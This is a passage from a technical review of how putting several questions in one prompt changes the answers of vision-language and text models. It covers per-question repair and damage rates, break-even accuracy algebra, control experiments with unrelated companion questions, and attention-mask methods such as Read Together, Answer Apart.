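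Their prompts included worked examples. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, left these out and found a similarly small loss on classification tasks, from 75.5% to 72.3% on average over seven models. Accuracy fell further when a prompt mixed different kinds of reasoning problem, each from a different benchmark. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B then did worse than their separate scores predicted in 81.7% of comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points.

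Earlier answers can also help when the model copies their method, whereas LLaVA copied the answer itself. In *Auto-Demo Prompting*, Feng, Hong and Zhang (2024) told models to repeat each question before answering it, so that each finished question and answer could serve as an example for the next. With 16 problems per prompt, GPT-4o scored 95.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against 95.3% with one problem per prompt. The difference is tiny, but grouping the problems did not lower accuracy as it usually does.

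### Newer models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, give conflicting results. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on maths, science and programming problems. The table compares accuracy with one problem per prompt to average accuracy over prompts of several sizes, from 3 to 12 problems for GSM8K and 2 to 5 for AIME 2024, a hard maths competition for school students.

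| Model | GSM8K, one | GSM8K, several | AIME 2024, one | AIME 2024, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.20% | 96.16% | 81.66% | 52.49% |
| o4-mini | 93.71% | 93.07% | 73.33% | 49.69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.23% | 91.28% | 76.67% | 26.60% |

Grouping lowered accuracy on hard problems but not on easy ones. Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to overthinking, meaning long and redundant reasoning even on simple problems. They report that raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were not running out of room to write.

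Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 up to 15 questions per prompt and found that average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, while the models wrote 76% fewer reasoning tokens. They argue that grouping questions keeps the models from overthinking. Part of the gain arose because a model asked one question at a time sometimes reasoned until it ran out of tokens, and this was scored as a wrong answer.

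One odd result also accounts for more than a third of DeepSeek-R1's average gain. Its score rose from 71% to 97% on SciTab, a test of claims about scientific tables, while o1's rose only from 70% to 71%.

In both studies, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, where the two overlap most closely. Most of Srivastava and colleagues' questions were also far easier than AIME problems. Reading five objects off an image is presumably closer in difficulty to those easier questions, though none of these results involve images.

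*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested more recent text models, 16 in all, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model was given between 2 and 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. Success rates declined slightly up to about 100 items and fell below 20% for every model at 2,000. Shuffling the items made little difference.

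Two features of this design make grouping look worse than it would under field accuracy. One misjudged review is usually enough to make the total wrong, so the score behaves more like all-correct accuracy. The researchers also kept only items that every model had answered correctly when asked individually. This ensures that the items are easy, but the test therefore can't detect any answers that grouping improves.

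There is less evidence on images. *Dive into the Scene* (2026) still describes multi-object hallucination as less explored than the general kind, and no one seems to have published a rerun of ROPE on the leading commercial models of late 2026. The closest recent test, by Guo and colleagues, used open models and up to 16 questions per scene. Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 62.8% when the questions were asked separately and 60.2% when they were asked together. On another dataset, which had five questions per scene like ROPE, the averages were 64.3% separately and 64.4% together. Averages this close could mean that asking together changes few answers, or that it changes many in both directions and the changes cancel out.

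## Counting the answers that joint querying repairs and damages

A question-by-question comparison can distinguish these two possibilities, which averages can't. Guo and colleagues checked whether each model got each question right under separate querying and under joint querying. All 22 open models in their study got many questions right only when asked separately and many others right only when asked jointly, including models whose average accuracy hardly changed.

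The repair rate is the share of answers that are wrong when questions are asked separately but become right under joint querying. The damage rate is the share of answers that are right when questions are asked separately but become wrong under joint querying. The two rates have different denominators, which is important below.

The main test used 100 photographs from a dataset called Densely Captioned Images (DCI) and 1,597 short-answer questions about colours, counts, positions, printed text and similar things. Each joint prompt held up to 16 questions about one photograph. The separate prompt had the same instructions and numbered its only question "1.", so a difference in wording can't explain the results, as it might in ROPE. These are five of the 22 models, with the pooled figures:

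| Model | Accuracy, separate | Repair rate | Damage rate | Net shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 43.9% | 24.8% | 30.8% | +0.4 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 53.4% | 29.8% | 14.3% | +6.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.5% | 16.8% | 29.2% | −12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.2% | 24.6% | 7.6% | +0.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% | +1.1 |
| All 22 models | 63.6% | 19.9% | 14.1% | −1.7 |

Joint querying lowered accuracy for 15 models and raised it for seven. Both the largest loss and the largest gain in the table were from InternVL models, and the change was not consistently related to a model's accuracy. Joint querying repaired between 15.4% and 29.8% of each model's errors, while the damage rate fell from 30.8% in one of the weakest models to 4.7% in the strongest.

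(The averages of 62.8% and 60.2% given earlier are for 14 of these models and come from runs that produced one answer at a time with the earlier answers held fixed. The figures here come from ordinary runs in which the model wrote all its answers in one go.)

### From two rates to one shift

Let a be a model's accuracy under separate querying, r its repair rate and d its damage rate. A share 1 − a of the answers starts out wrong, and joint querying repairs a fraction r of them. A share a starts out right, and joint querying damages a fraction d of them. The change in accuracy is therefore

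net shift = (1 − a)r − ad

For InternVL3-8B, the formula gives 0.375 × 0.168 − 0.625 × 0.292 = 0.063 − 0.183 = −0.120, or −12.0 points. For Gemma-4-31B, it gives 0.232 × 0.203 − 0.768 × 0.047 = 0.047 − 0.036 = +0.011, or +1.1 points. Both results match the published shifts, as they must, because the formula holds for any two sets of answers to the same questions.

Models with the same average gain can differ widely in how many of their answers change. MiniCPM-V-4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B both gained 0.4 points from joint querying. It repaired 13.9% of all MiniCPM's answers and damaged 13.5%, so more than a quarter switched between right and wrong. For Qwen, it repaired 6.1% and damaged 5.7%.

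Joint querying repaired 13.9% of all answers for MiniCPM and 4.7% for Gemma-4-31B, and it damaged 13.5% and 3.6%, respectively. It may be simpler to say that the strongest models change fewer answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Guo and colleagues describe repair as steady across models and damage as falling with capability. That is true of the rates, but a strong model has fewer errors to repair, so a steady rate produces fewer repairs.

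Setting the net shift to zero gives the accuracy at which repairs and damage cancel out:

(1 − a)r = ad, so a = r / (r + d)

Joint querying raises a model's accuracy when its separate accuracy is below this break-even point and lowers it when its separate accuracy is above. InternVL3-8B lost accuracy because its separate accuracy was 62.5%, above its break-even point of 36.5%. Gemma-4-31B gained accuracy because its separate accuracy was 76.8%, below its break-even point of 81.2%.

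The formula also works for whole records, if a is the share of records with every field correct. GPT-4o got 96% of the CORDv2 receipts fully right with separate prompts. At that level, a damage rate of 2% would cancel a repair rate of 48%, so its small gain from joint querying required that almost no correct receipts were damaged. A model's break-even point depends on the questions, since harder ones would lower a and probably change r and d as well.

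The same algebra appears in research on models that revise their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if both rates stay constant over repeated rounds of revision, accuracy converges to r / (r + d), whatever its starting value. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, used this limit to study what happens when a user keeps sending messages like "Think again" that add no information. Accuracy usually fell, but GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, rose by roughly 2 points from about 10%. The researchers suggest this may be due to random switching.

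Guessing can raise accuracy when a model starts below chance. Suppose a model replaces a share s of its answers with guesses that are right with probability g. Then the repair rate is r = sg, the damage rate is d = s(1 − g), and the break-even accuracy is g. On questions with five options, g is 20%, so a model that starts at 10% will improve by guessing. A positive repair rate, or even a net gain, is therefore not enough to show that the companion questions helped the model extract information from the image.

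Counts of repaired and damaged answers also allow a paired significance test, McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. It divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, and a result beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. The rates for Gemma-4-31B imply about 75 repaired answers and 58 damaged ones, which gives 17 / √133, or about 1.5. By this rough test, only two of the seven gains are unlikely to be chance, those of InternVL3.5-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-27B (+2.1 points).

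Even that is a little generous, because questions about the same photograph share a prompt and aren't independent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives versions of the test that adjust for such clusters. It also reports an extreme case of cancellation between two language models. On 241 questions, exactly one of the two models was right, but each was right on about half of these, so their scores differed by a single question.

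### Would any other text have done the same?

When a model is nearly undecided between two answers, almost any change to the prompt can change its answer, and some changes will turn a wrong answer into a right one. To estimate how many repairs arise this way, Guo and colleagues kept the photograph and the scored question but replaced the other questions.

In one control, the companion questions were arithmetic problems, alphabetical sorting and word counts, none of which needed an image. They matched the original questions in length and numbering. In another control, the companions were DCI questions about a different photograph, which the model could not see. Because these often had no answer, all the prompts in this experiment, including the separate ones, included an instruction to write "N/A" if the model couldn't answer.

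The repair rates below are pooled over all 22 models:

| Companion questions | Position 1 | Positions 2–5 | Positions 6–10 | Positions 11–16 | Positions 2–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image | 11.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Text only | 10.0% | 17.3% | 16.1% | 14.5% | 15.7% |
| Another image | 8.3% | 15.7% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 13.7% |

With arithmetic and spelling tasks, which are unrelated to the photograph, the repair rate was 15.7%, about 70% of the rate with questions about the same image. Much of the repair therefore looks like answer changes that other text would also have caused. These changes may not all be random, because text-only questions may also give the model useful practice with the answer format, although they can't indicate where in the image to look.

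The proportion of repair that depends on the scene varies between models. MiniCPM-V-4.6 repaired 22.0% of its errors with questions about the same image and 20.6% with text-only questions, so almost none of its repair depended on the scene. For the five most accurate models, the text-only rate was roughly half to two-thirds of the same-image rate. Same-image questions had the higher repair rate in all 22 models, by 1.4 to 14.1 points, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

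Damage at positions 2 to 16 was 14.4% with questions about the same image, 15.6% with text-only questions and 28.3% with questions about another image. If accuracy under separate querying was close to the 63.6% measured with the standard prompt, the formula gives net accuracy losses of about 1, 4 and 13 points. By this estimate, accuracy was about 3 points higher with relevant companion questions than with irrelevant ones of the same length, but still slightly lower than with no companion questions.

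The third control is the hardest to interpret because a model that has just written "N/A" several times may write it again for a question it could have answered, much as LLaVA repeated its earlier object labels. This would raise damage and lower repair. Qwen3.5-4B damaged 62.1% of its right answers in this condition, compared with 15.8% with text-only questions, so such repetition seems likely. The text-only control better shows the effect of extra text alone.

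### Flips that a stable average hides

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied such flips in *When Irrelevant Text Matters* by adding an unrelated Wikipedia passage after each yes/no question about an image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on one dataset did not change, though 7.6% of its answers flipped. On another dataset, InternVL3-8B gained 0.5 points while 5.6% of its answers flipped. Every flip on a yes/no question either repairs a wrong answer or damages a right one, so repairs and damages must have been nearly equal in number.

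They also measured the strength of each model's preference as the margin log P(yes) − log P(no). Answers with margins near zero flipped most often. On one of the datasets, the added text changed LLaVA's margin m to roughly 0.55m − 1.05, which scales every margin down and then shifts it towards "no". A "yes" therefore becomes a "no" if its original margin was below about 1.9, which means the model had given "yes" up to about seven times the probability of "no". This shift repairs weak wrong "yes" answers and damages weak right ones, even if the model perceives the image no better or worse than before.

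Newer commercial models' answers also flip between right and wrong, at least on text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. They ran each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without, then measured how much accuracy changed on each question, regardless of direction. After subtracting the change expected from repeated sampling alone, GPT-5.5's chance of a right answer still moved by an average of 1.4 to 4.9 points per question. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the average change reached 13.6 points on one benchmark, where the added text also raised average accuracy by 8.5 points.

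The changes were concentrated in a minority of questions. GPT-5.4's overall score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell by only 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 26 points. Different models changed on different questions, and the average correlation between their changes on that benchmark was zero. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

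Zhang and colleagues also tried real text, including a history of 20 other questions from the same benchmark with the model's answers. The question history, which was the closest to joint querying, produced a larger average change per question than random tokens, web pages or made-up words. Even ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect.

Even the order of the questions can change an answer. Tan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ViDM*, gave Qwen3.5-4B the same image and eight questions in forward and reverse order, and some answers switched between right and wrong. Supplying the correct earlier answers did not remove the effect, since the model's confidence in an answer still depended on where its question stood in the list. Guo and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with three random orders. Pooling the three changed a model's joint accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but several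 models had net shifts smaller than that.

### The part that depends on the scene

The position results are the best behavioural evidence that some of the repair is not generic. When the model answers the first question, it has read the whole list but has no earlier questions to draw on. Repair for that question was only 1.1 points higher with questions about the same image than with text-only questions. The difference grew to 3.0 points at positions 2 to 5, 5.7 at positions 6 to 10 and 9.4 at positions 11 to 16. If the extra repair came only from a longer prompt, text-only questions should also have helped more towards the end of the list, but they helped less.

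One simple explanation would be that an earlier question had already pointed to the same object. Guo and colleagues checked this on the 1,402 questions that had a box around the target, comparing each box with those of earlier questions. They measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and treated anything below 0.1 as no overlap. The repair rate for non-overlapping targets was 18.6% at positions 2 to 5, 21.2% at positions 6 to 10 and 22.5% at positions 11 to 16. Over positions 2 to 16 it averaged 20.9%, compared with 23.6% for overlapping targets and 15.0% for text-only questions on the full set of 1,402.

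So repair does not seem to require a second question about the same spot. But the measure would count a small box inside one eleven times its size as separate, because their overlap is only 1/11, or 0.09. An earlier question about a man could therefore have helped with a later one about his hat, and the pair would still be in the non-overlapping group.

These counts also don't show what the model gets from the earlier questions. The model can learn from a question that mentions "the man in the dark suit" that there is such a man, and this could help even if it used the image no differently. Guo and colleagues used attention measurements and masking to separate this effect from a change in how the model uses the image.

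### Web pages, tables and everyday scenes

They also compared the two ways of asking on three other datasets, using the 14 models that supported those internal tests. WebUI contains screenshots of web pages, FinTabNet contains financial tables, and GQA contains images of everyday scenes.

| Dataset | Questions per image | Repair rate, lowest to highest model | Repair rate, pooled | Average accuracy, separate → joint |
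|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebUI | 10 | 12.9% to 25.9% | 17.3% | 72.6% → 67.3% |
| FinTabNet | 20 | 14.7% to 46.8% | 20.2% | 46.9% → 46.6% |
| GQA | 5 | 7.8% to 19.0% | 14.2% | 64.3% → 64.4% |

The nearly identical GQA averages turn out to hide changes in both directions. The models got 35.7% of the questions wrong under separate querying and repaired 14.2% of those, which comes to about 5% of all answers. Since the average stayed put, they must have damaged about as many. On FinTabNet the same calculation gives about 11% repaired and a similar share damaged. (This is approximate, because the joint accuracies come from the runs with fixed earlier answers and the repair rates from ordinary runs.)

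The FinTabNet results also show that repair rates can mislead when the number of errors is ignored. Gemma-4-31B had the highest repair rate, 46.8%, but it made few errors under separate querying, so its repairs amounted to about 5% of all answers. Qwen3-VL-2B had the lowest rate, 14.7%, but joint querying repaired about 12% of all its answers because 84% had been wrong under separate querying.

The tables are the closest of these datasets to document extraction, but the consistent gains seen on receipts did not appear there. With joint querying, Ministral-3-8B's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 39.1%, while Gemma-4-E4B's fell from 65.3% to 56.5%. InternVL3-8B lost accuracy on all three datasets, most of all on web pages, where it fell from 70.4% to 44.1%.

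On WebUI, FinTabNet and GQA, the repair rate was higher after the first position. Between the first and last positions, it rose from 12.3% to 18.3% on WebUI, from 12.4% to 21.4% on FinTabNet and from 9.7% to 15.7% on GQA. Guo and colleagues report the text-only control just for DCI, so their results don't show how much of this rise depended on the image.

### Reasoning models and complete records

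Guo and colleagues tested 22 open models, each with at most 35 billion parameters, and switched reasoning off. Both choices limit how well the rates generalize to the leading commercial models of late 2026.

Reasoning probably reduces flipping. In the experiments with made-up words, even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, but more reasoning did not remove what remained. GPT-4.1 has no such setting, but telling it to work step by step cut its average change per question on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. A VLM that reasons about each field might therefore show less repair and less damage than Guo and colleagues found. But these experiments used text questions, and the added text contained no questions to answer.

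Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put several text questions in one prompt with reasoning on. They selected science questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when each was asked alone. With ten of these in one prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 points.

This selection leaves almost no wrong answers to repair. With a close to 1, the term (1 − a)r is nearly zero, and the net shift is roughly the negative of the damage rate. On the same benchmark without that filter, and with six questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell much less, from 89.5% to 88.7%. The smaller prompts may explain part of the difference, but repairs could only show up in the second test.

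Guo and colleagues also scored each question separately and don't report how often a model answered every question about an image correctly. Their repair and damage rates aren't enough to calculate that number, because it depends on which images the changed answers belong to.

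## What happens inside the model when questions share a prompt

According to Guo and colleagues, joint querying helps during prefill, when the tokens of earlier questions take in information from the image and a later question draws on those tokens to find the object it asks about. Part of the harm comes afterwards, in decoding, because the model writes each answer with all the other questions still in the sequence. They tested this explanation on the 14 of their 22 models that let them control which tokens can draw on which.

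### How image information gets into question tokens

The image tokens come before the questions, so the questions cannot affect them. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, checked this in Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing the states of the image tokens with those from a run on the image alone. With the question after the image, the cosine similarity (1 when two states point in the same direction) averaged 0.91, and they attribute the small gap to the system prompt in front of the image. With the question before the image, it averaged 0.86 and fell to 0.62 for the most affected tokens.

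Guo and colleagues put the questions after the image, so any help has to come through the text tokens. Text tokens do pick up image information. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traced this information through LLaVA models that answered one question at a time. In the lower layers, information about the whole picture moved into the question tokens. Information about the relevant objects followed in the middle layers, and the higher layers passed the result to the last position, where the answer begins.

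Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, showed how much visual information question tokens can hold. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise but replaced the states of its question tokens with states from a run on the real image. The model still chose the right answer from a set of possible answers at least 82% of the time on every task.

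In both studies, the tokens belonged to the question the model was answering. Guo and colleagues propose that the tokens of other questions about the same scene also carry useful image information.

### More attention on the right object

Their first evidence is a measure called the attention ratio, which they adapted from Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*. At the last token of a question, before the model has written any answer, they compute

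attention ratio = average attention on the target's box / average attention on boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image

and average it over the layers. A ratio of 1 is what chance would give. Under separate querying the models already had ratios between 1.75 and 4.01, and joint querying raised them in all 14, to between 1.01 and 1.55 times the separate value. These are six of the models, with the separate ratio set to 1:

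| Model | Joint querying | Text-only companion questions | Earlier questions blocked from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-3B | 1.012 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.073 | 0.965 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.106 | 0.972 | 1.005 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.149 | 0.995 | 1.066 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.340 | 1.269 | 1.286 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.554 | 1.355 | 1.534 |

Text-only companion questions lowered the ratio in nine of the 14 models, so a longer prompt does not explain the rise in those models. In the Gemma models, however, most of the increase also appeared with text-only companions, which contain no information about the scene.

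A higher ratio doesn't always mean that the target gets more of the model's total attention. In one example, Ministral-3-8B had to say which way a woman in a gymnasium was facing. It answered incorrectly in the separate prompt and correctly in the joint one, and the target's share of the attention on the image rose from 9.4% to 18.7%. But the joint prompt contained much more text, and the image's share of all attention fell from 26.6% to 12.7%. The target therefore received about 2.5% of all attention in the separate prompt (9.4% of 26.6%) and 2.4% in the joint one (18.7% of 12.7%), while the rest of the image received much less in the joint prompt.

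A higher ratio also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. InternVL3-8B's ratio rose by 15%, yet the model lost 12 points under joint querying. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues found similarly strong attention to the correct region whether or not a model answered correctly.

### Cutting earlier questions off from the image

An attention map shows where the weights are, but it can't show whether the answer depends on them. Blocking a connection can, because the experimenter runs the same prompt with and without that connection and compares the answers. The method works on the formula for attention weights. If s(i, j) is the model's raw score for how much token i should draw on token j, the weight is

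w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) + m(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) + m(i, k))

where m is the mask and the sum runs over all tokens k. The mask is normally 0 for token i itself and every token before it, and −∞ for every token after it. Setting m(i, j) to −∞ for an earlier token makes that weight exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1.

For each scored question, Guo and colleagues blocked only the earlier questions from accessing the image. The scored question could still access the image and the full text of the earlier questions, including any hints in their wording. In both the blocked and unblocked runs, the model had no access to the other questions while writing its answer, so interference from them during decoding could not affect the comparison.

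Blocking lowered accuracy in all 14 models, by 1.77 points overall, with losses ranging from 0.07 points for Gemma-4-E4B to 4.05 for Qwen3-VL-32B. The loss grew with position, from 1.06 points at positions 2–5 to 2.56 points at positions 11–16, as one would expect if each earlier question adds some information. Of the repaired answers, 24.6% became wrong again. The attention ratio also fell in every model, and the gymnasium answer became wrong again.

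Cutting the earlier questions off from the image removed about a quarter of the repairs, so later questions benefit from more than the wording of earlier ones. The other three-quarters or so survived, which fits the earlier finding that text-only companions produced about 70% as many repairs as questions about the scene.

The block itself may also cause some of the loss. On 1,046 questions with a limited set of answers, Guo and colleagues compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of the strongest wrong one. Qwen3-VL-8B's average margin was 3.41 under separate querying, 4.09 in the unblocked joint run and 2.67 in the blocked run. If blocking had only removed the benefit of asking the questions together, the margin should have returned to about 3.41. It fell further, so question tokens with no access to the image seem to interfere with answering.

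A drop in accuracy after blocking a connection shows that the connection mattered in that test, but the model may normally use a connection even if blocking it causes no drop. For example, Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B normally recognises objects using information that the last position of the prompt takes directly from the image tokens. Blocking that connection did not lower accuracy because the model could get the same information from the question tokens.

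### Which layers matter

To find where in the model this happens, Guo and colleagues repeated the block in one window of neighbouring layers at a time, each covering about a sixth of the model's depth. For each model, they used up to 80 repaired questions and, for comparison, up to 80 questions that the model had answered correctly both separately and jointly.

| Model (number of layers) | Most sensitive window | Repaired answers lost | Comparison answers lost | Window where attention to the target fell most |
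|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B (34) | 12–17 | 20.0% | 6.3% | 15–20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (36) | 12–17 | 17.5% | 6.3% | 18–23 |
| Gemma-4-12B (48) | 16–23 | 23.8% | 1.3% | 24–31 |
| Gemma-4-31B (60) | 20–29 | 33.8% | 3.9% | 30–39 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (64) | 35–45 | 18.8% | 4.7% | 40–50 |

In 12 of the 14 models, the most sensitive window was centred between 30% and 64% of the way through the layers. Questions answered correctly both times are an imperfect control, because repaired answers have already changed once and are probably easier to change again by any means. A better control is the same set of repaired questions with the block in the last third of the layers, where the models lost at most 5% of them.

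For the last column of the table, Guo and colleagues blocked the earlier questions from the image in every layer and identified the layers where the current question's attention ratio dropped most. In every model, this window started 3 to 11 layers after the most sensitive window. They conclude that image information reaches the earlier questions first, and that a few layers later, information from those questions reaches the current question and shifts its attention to its own target.

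The order is plausible, but the timing is rough because the two windows overlap in Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. There is also less evidence for the later step, because the experiments cut the connection from the image to the earlier questions but not the one from the earlier questions to the current question. The evidence for the later step is therefore the timing of the attention changes.

The account may also fit short answers better than long ones. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B with one question at a time. When it answered directly, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy, but blocking the answer tokens did not. When it reasoned step by step, blocking the answer tokens lowered accuracy too. Guo and colleagues asked for short answers with reasoning switched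 off, so nearly all the useful attention to the image probably occurred during prefill.

### Damage while the model writes its answers

Question 1 can be used to study decoding alone. No other question comes before it, so after prefill its tokens have the same states as in a separate prompt. However, the model can still attend to the other 15 questions when it generates the answer.

The 14 models gave 1,384 answers to a first question. Asking the questions together made 127 correct answers wrong and 53 wrong answers correct. When Guo and colleagues hid the later questions while the model wrote this answer, those counts fell to 61 and 24. About half of the changes in each direction therefore depended on access to the later questions during decoding. Earlier questions about the scene cannot explain those corrections, because there were none.

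Some answers still changed when the later questions were hidden, even though the model then had only the image, the instructions and question 1 to draw on, as in separate querying. Tiny rounding differences can change a few answers, but they should correct about as many as they make wrong, and 61 to 24 is too uneven for that. One possible cause is the line break after the question, which some models merge with the question mark into a single token. Whatever the cause, some of the accuracy loss attributed to joint querying seems to come from small differences in how the evaluator builds the prompt.

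When the prompt contained the whole list of questions, hiding the other questions during decoding reduced the number of damaged answers by only about a sixth, from 2,028 to 1,686. Most of the damage must have other sources, such as changes to the question's own tokens during prefill, or the earlier answers, which stayed in the sequence where a model may copy them.

### Two ways to change the mask

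Two methods use masks to control what questions share. For the third of several questions, they compare with ordinary querying as follows:

| Method | Question 3 can draw on | Answer 3 can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate querying | Image, itself | Image, question 3 |
| Joint querying | Image, questions 1–2, itself | Image, all questions, answers 1–2 |
| Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding | Image, itself | Image, question 3 |
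| Read Together, Answer Apart | Image, questions 1–2, itself | Image, question 3, answers 1–2 |

To make separate querying faster, Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, put all the questions in one prompt but isolate them completely from one another. Token i can draw on token j only if j belongs to the shared material or to the same question and answer as i, and j does not come after i in that question's own order. In the formula above, m is 0 for these pairs and −∞ for all others.

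The method also renumbers the tokens, because a model uses position numbers to measure the distance between tokens. Suppose the receipt prompt has 20 instruction tokens, 576 image tokens and five questions of 12 tokens each. Every question then starts at position 596, counting from 0, and every answer at position 608, as they would if each question were asked alone. The model generates the answers in parallel, adding one token to each at every step.

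Each token then has the same context at the same distances as in a separate prompt, so in exact arithmetic the answers are identical. In tests on text models, between 91.3% and 100% of answers matched those from separate prompts word for word, and Glavas and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding. The method answered up to about seven times as many questions per second. *LOCUS* (2026) applies the same principle to images by processing each image once and then running each question as a branch that cannot draw on the others.

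If the questions are completely isolated from one another, companion questions can no longer cause errors or correct them. On the receipt from the first section, isolation should give the same answers as asking each question separately, including 43.636 for the total.

Guo and colleagues designed Read Together, Answer Apart to keep the repairs. Prefill runs as in ordinary joint querying, so later questions can still draw on earlier ones. During decoding, the mask for answer k sets m to −∞ in two more cases:

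- from a token of answer k to a token of any other question
- from a token of an earlier answer to a token of any question after k

The rule for earlier answers prevents them from passing on information from later questions. The method, which needs no training, also renumbers the answer tokens so that they directly follow question k.

### Where the second method fails

Read Together, Answer Apart recovered about 70% of the accuracy that joint querying had lost on the DCI photographs. The results were weaker on some of the other datasets:

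| Dataset | Separate | Joint | Read Together, Answer Apart | Models that improved over joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 62.8% | 60.2% | 62.0% | 12 of 14 |
| WebUI | 72.6% | 67.3% | 69.6% | 10 of 14 |
| FinTabNet | 46.9% | 46.6% | 46.3% | 8 of 14 |
| GQA | 64.3% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 5 of 14 |

The largest gain was on web pages, where InternVL3-8B rose from 44.1% to 55.4%, still far below its 70.4% under separate querying. On GQA, joint querying had not lowered accuracy on average, so there was little to recover. On the financial tables, Gemma-4-E2B fell from 45.3% to 32.8% and Gemma-4-E4B from 56.5% to 54.0%, while the other 12 models gained 0.9 points on average. Guo and colleagues do not determine the cause. Some layers in these two Gemma models can attend only to the last 512 tokens, and with 20 questions in the prompt, the mask may hide most of those tokens.

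Even on DCI, only six of the 14 models did at least as well as with separate querying. The gain of 1.80 points came from the best of three question orders, and the other two gave gains of 1.28 and 1.30 points. In all these runs, the earlier answers came from an ordinary joint run, so the results don't show how the method would perform using its own earlier answers.

Tan and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit from masking when they trained Qwen3.5-4B to give all its answers in a single pass. Their mask prevents the position where the model reads off each answer from attending to other questions, but still lets the questions attend to one another. It raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 73.87% to 74.67%. Training on several question orders without the mask helped more, raising accuracy to 76.42%.

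Both Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding and Read Together, Answer Apart require control of the attention mask. Eight of Guo and colleagues' 22 open models did not support this, and users of closed models can change only the prompt, whether they use a chat window or an API. They can still get the same answers as complete isolation by sending each question in a separate prompt, though this costs more. No prompt can reproduce Read Together, Answer Apart, because any question the model can attend to during prefill stays available while it writes the answers.

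## What else changes when questions are put in one prompt

Combining five separate prompts into one usually changes the instructions and output format as well as the number of questions. A separate prompt may contain only a question about the tax on a receipt, while a joint prompt often specifies JSON output, describes each field, lists the fields in a fixed order and includes an instruction not to explain the answers. Any of these changes can affect accuracy by itself, so an evaluator who makes them all at once can't tell how much of the difference comes from requesting several fields together.

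The number of questions can easily be blamed for a drop in accuracy that another change to the prompt caused. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) tested MedGemma-27b-it, a medical VLM, on sorting about 17,000 images of bowel tissue into nine types. One prompt asked for the three most likely types with probabilities, and another asked for a probability for all nine. Asking for all nine lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on images from one medical centre and 13.4 points on images from another.

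The model's lower accuracy on the nine-way prompt seems to have come mainly from the prompt's last sentence, which forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer, and not from the request for more numbers. Removing that sentence raised accuracy by about 19 points at both centres. Without it, asking for nine probabilities rather than three made no clear difference. Joint prompts often contain a similar line to keep the reply short. Guo and colleagues used one ("Give only the answer, no explanation") in both their joint and separate prompts.

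### Asking for JSON

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free-form answers with four output formats, including JSON, on text problems. In six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format by blocking any token that would break it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request alone. In contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that for three open models on school maths problems, requesting JSON had a small effect or even helped, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 points.

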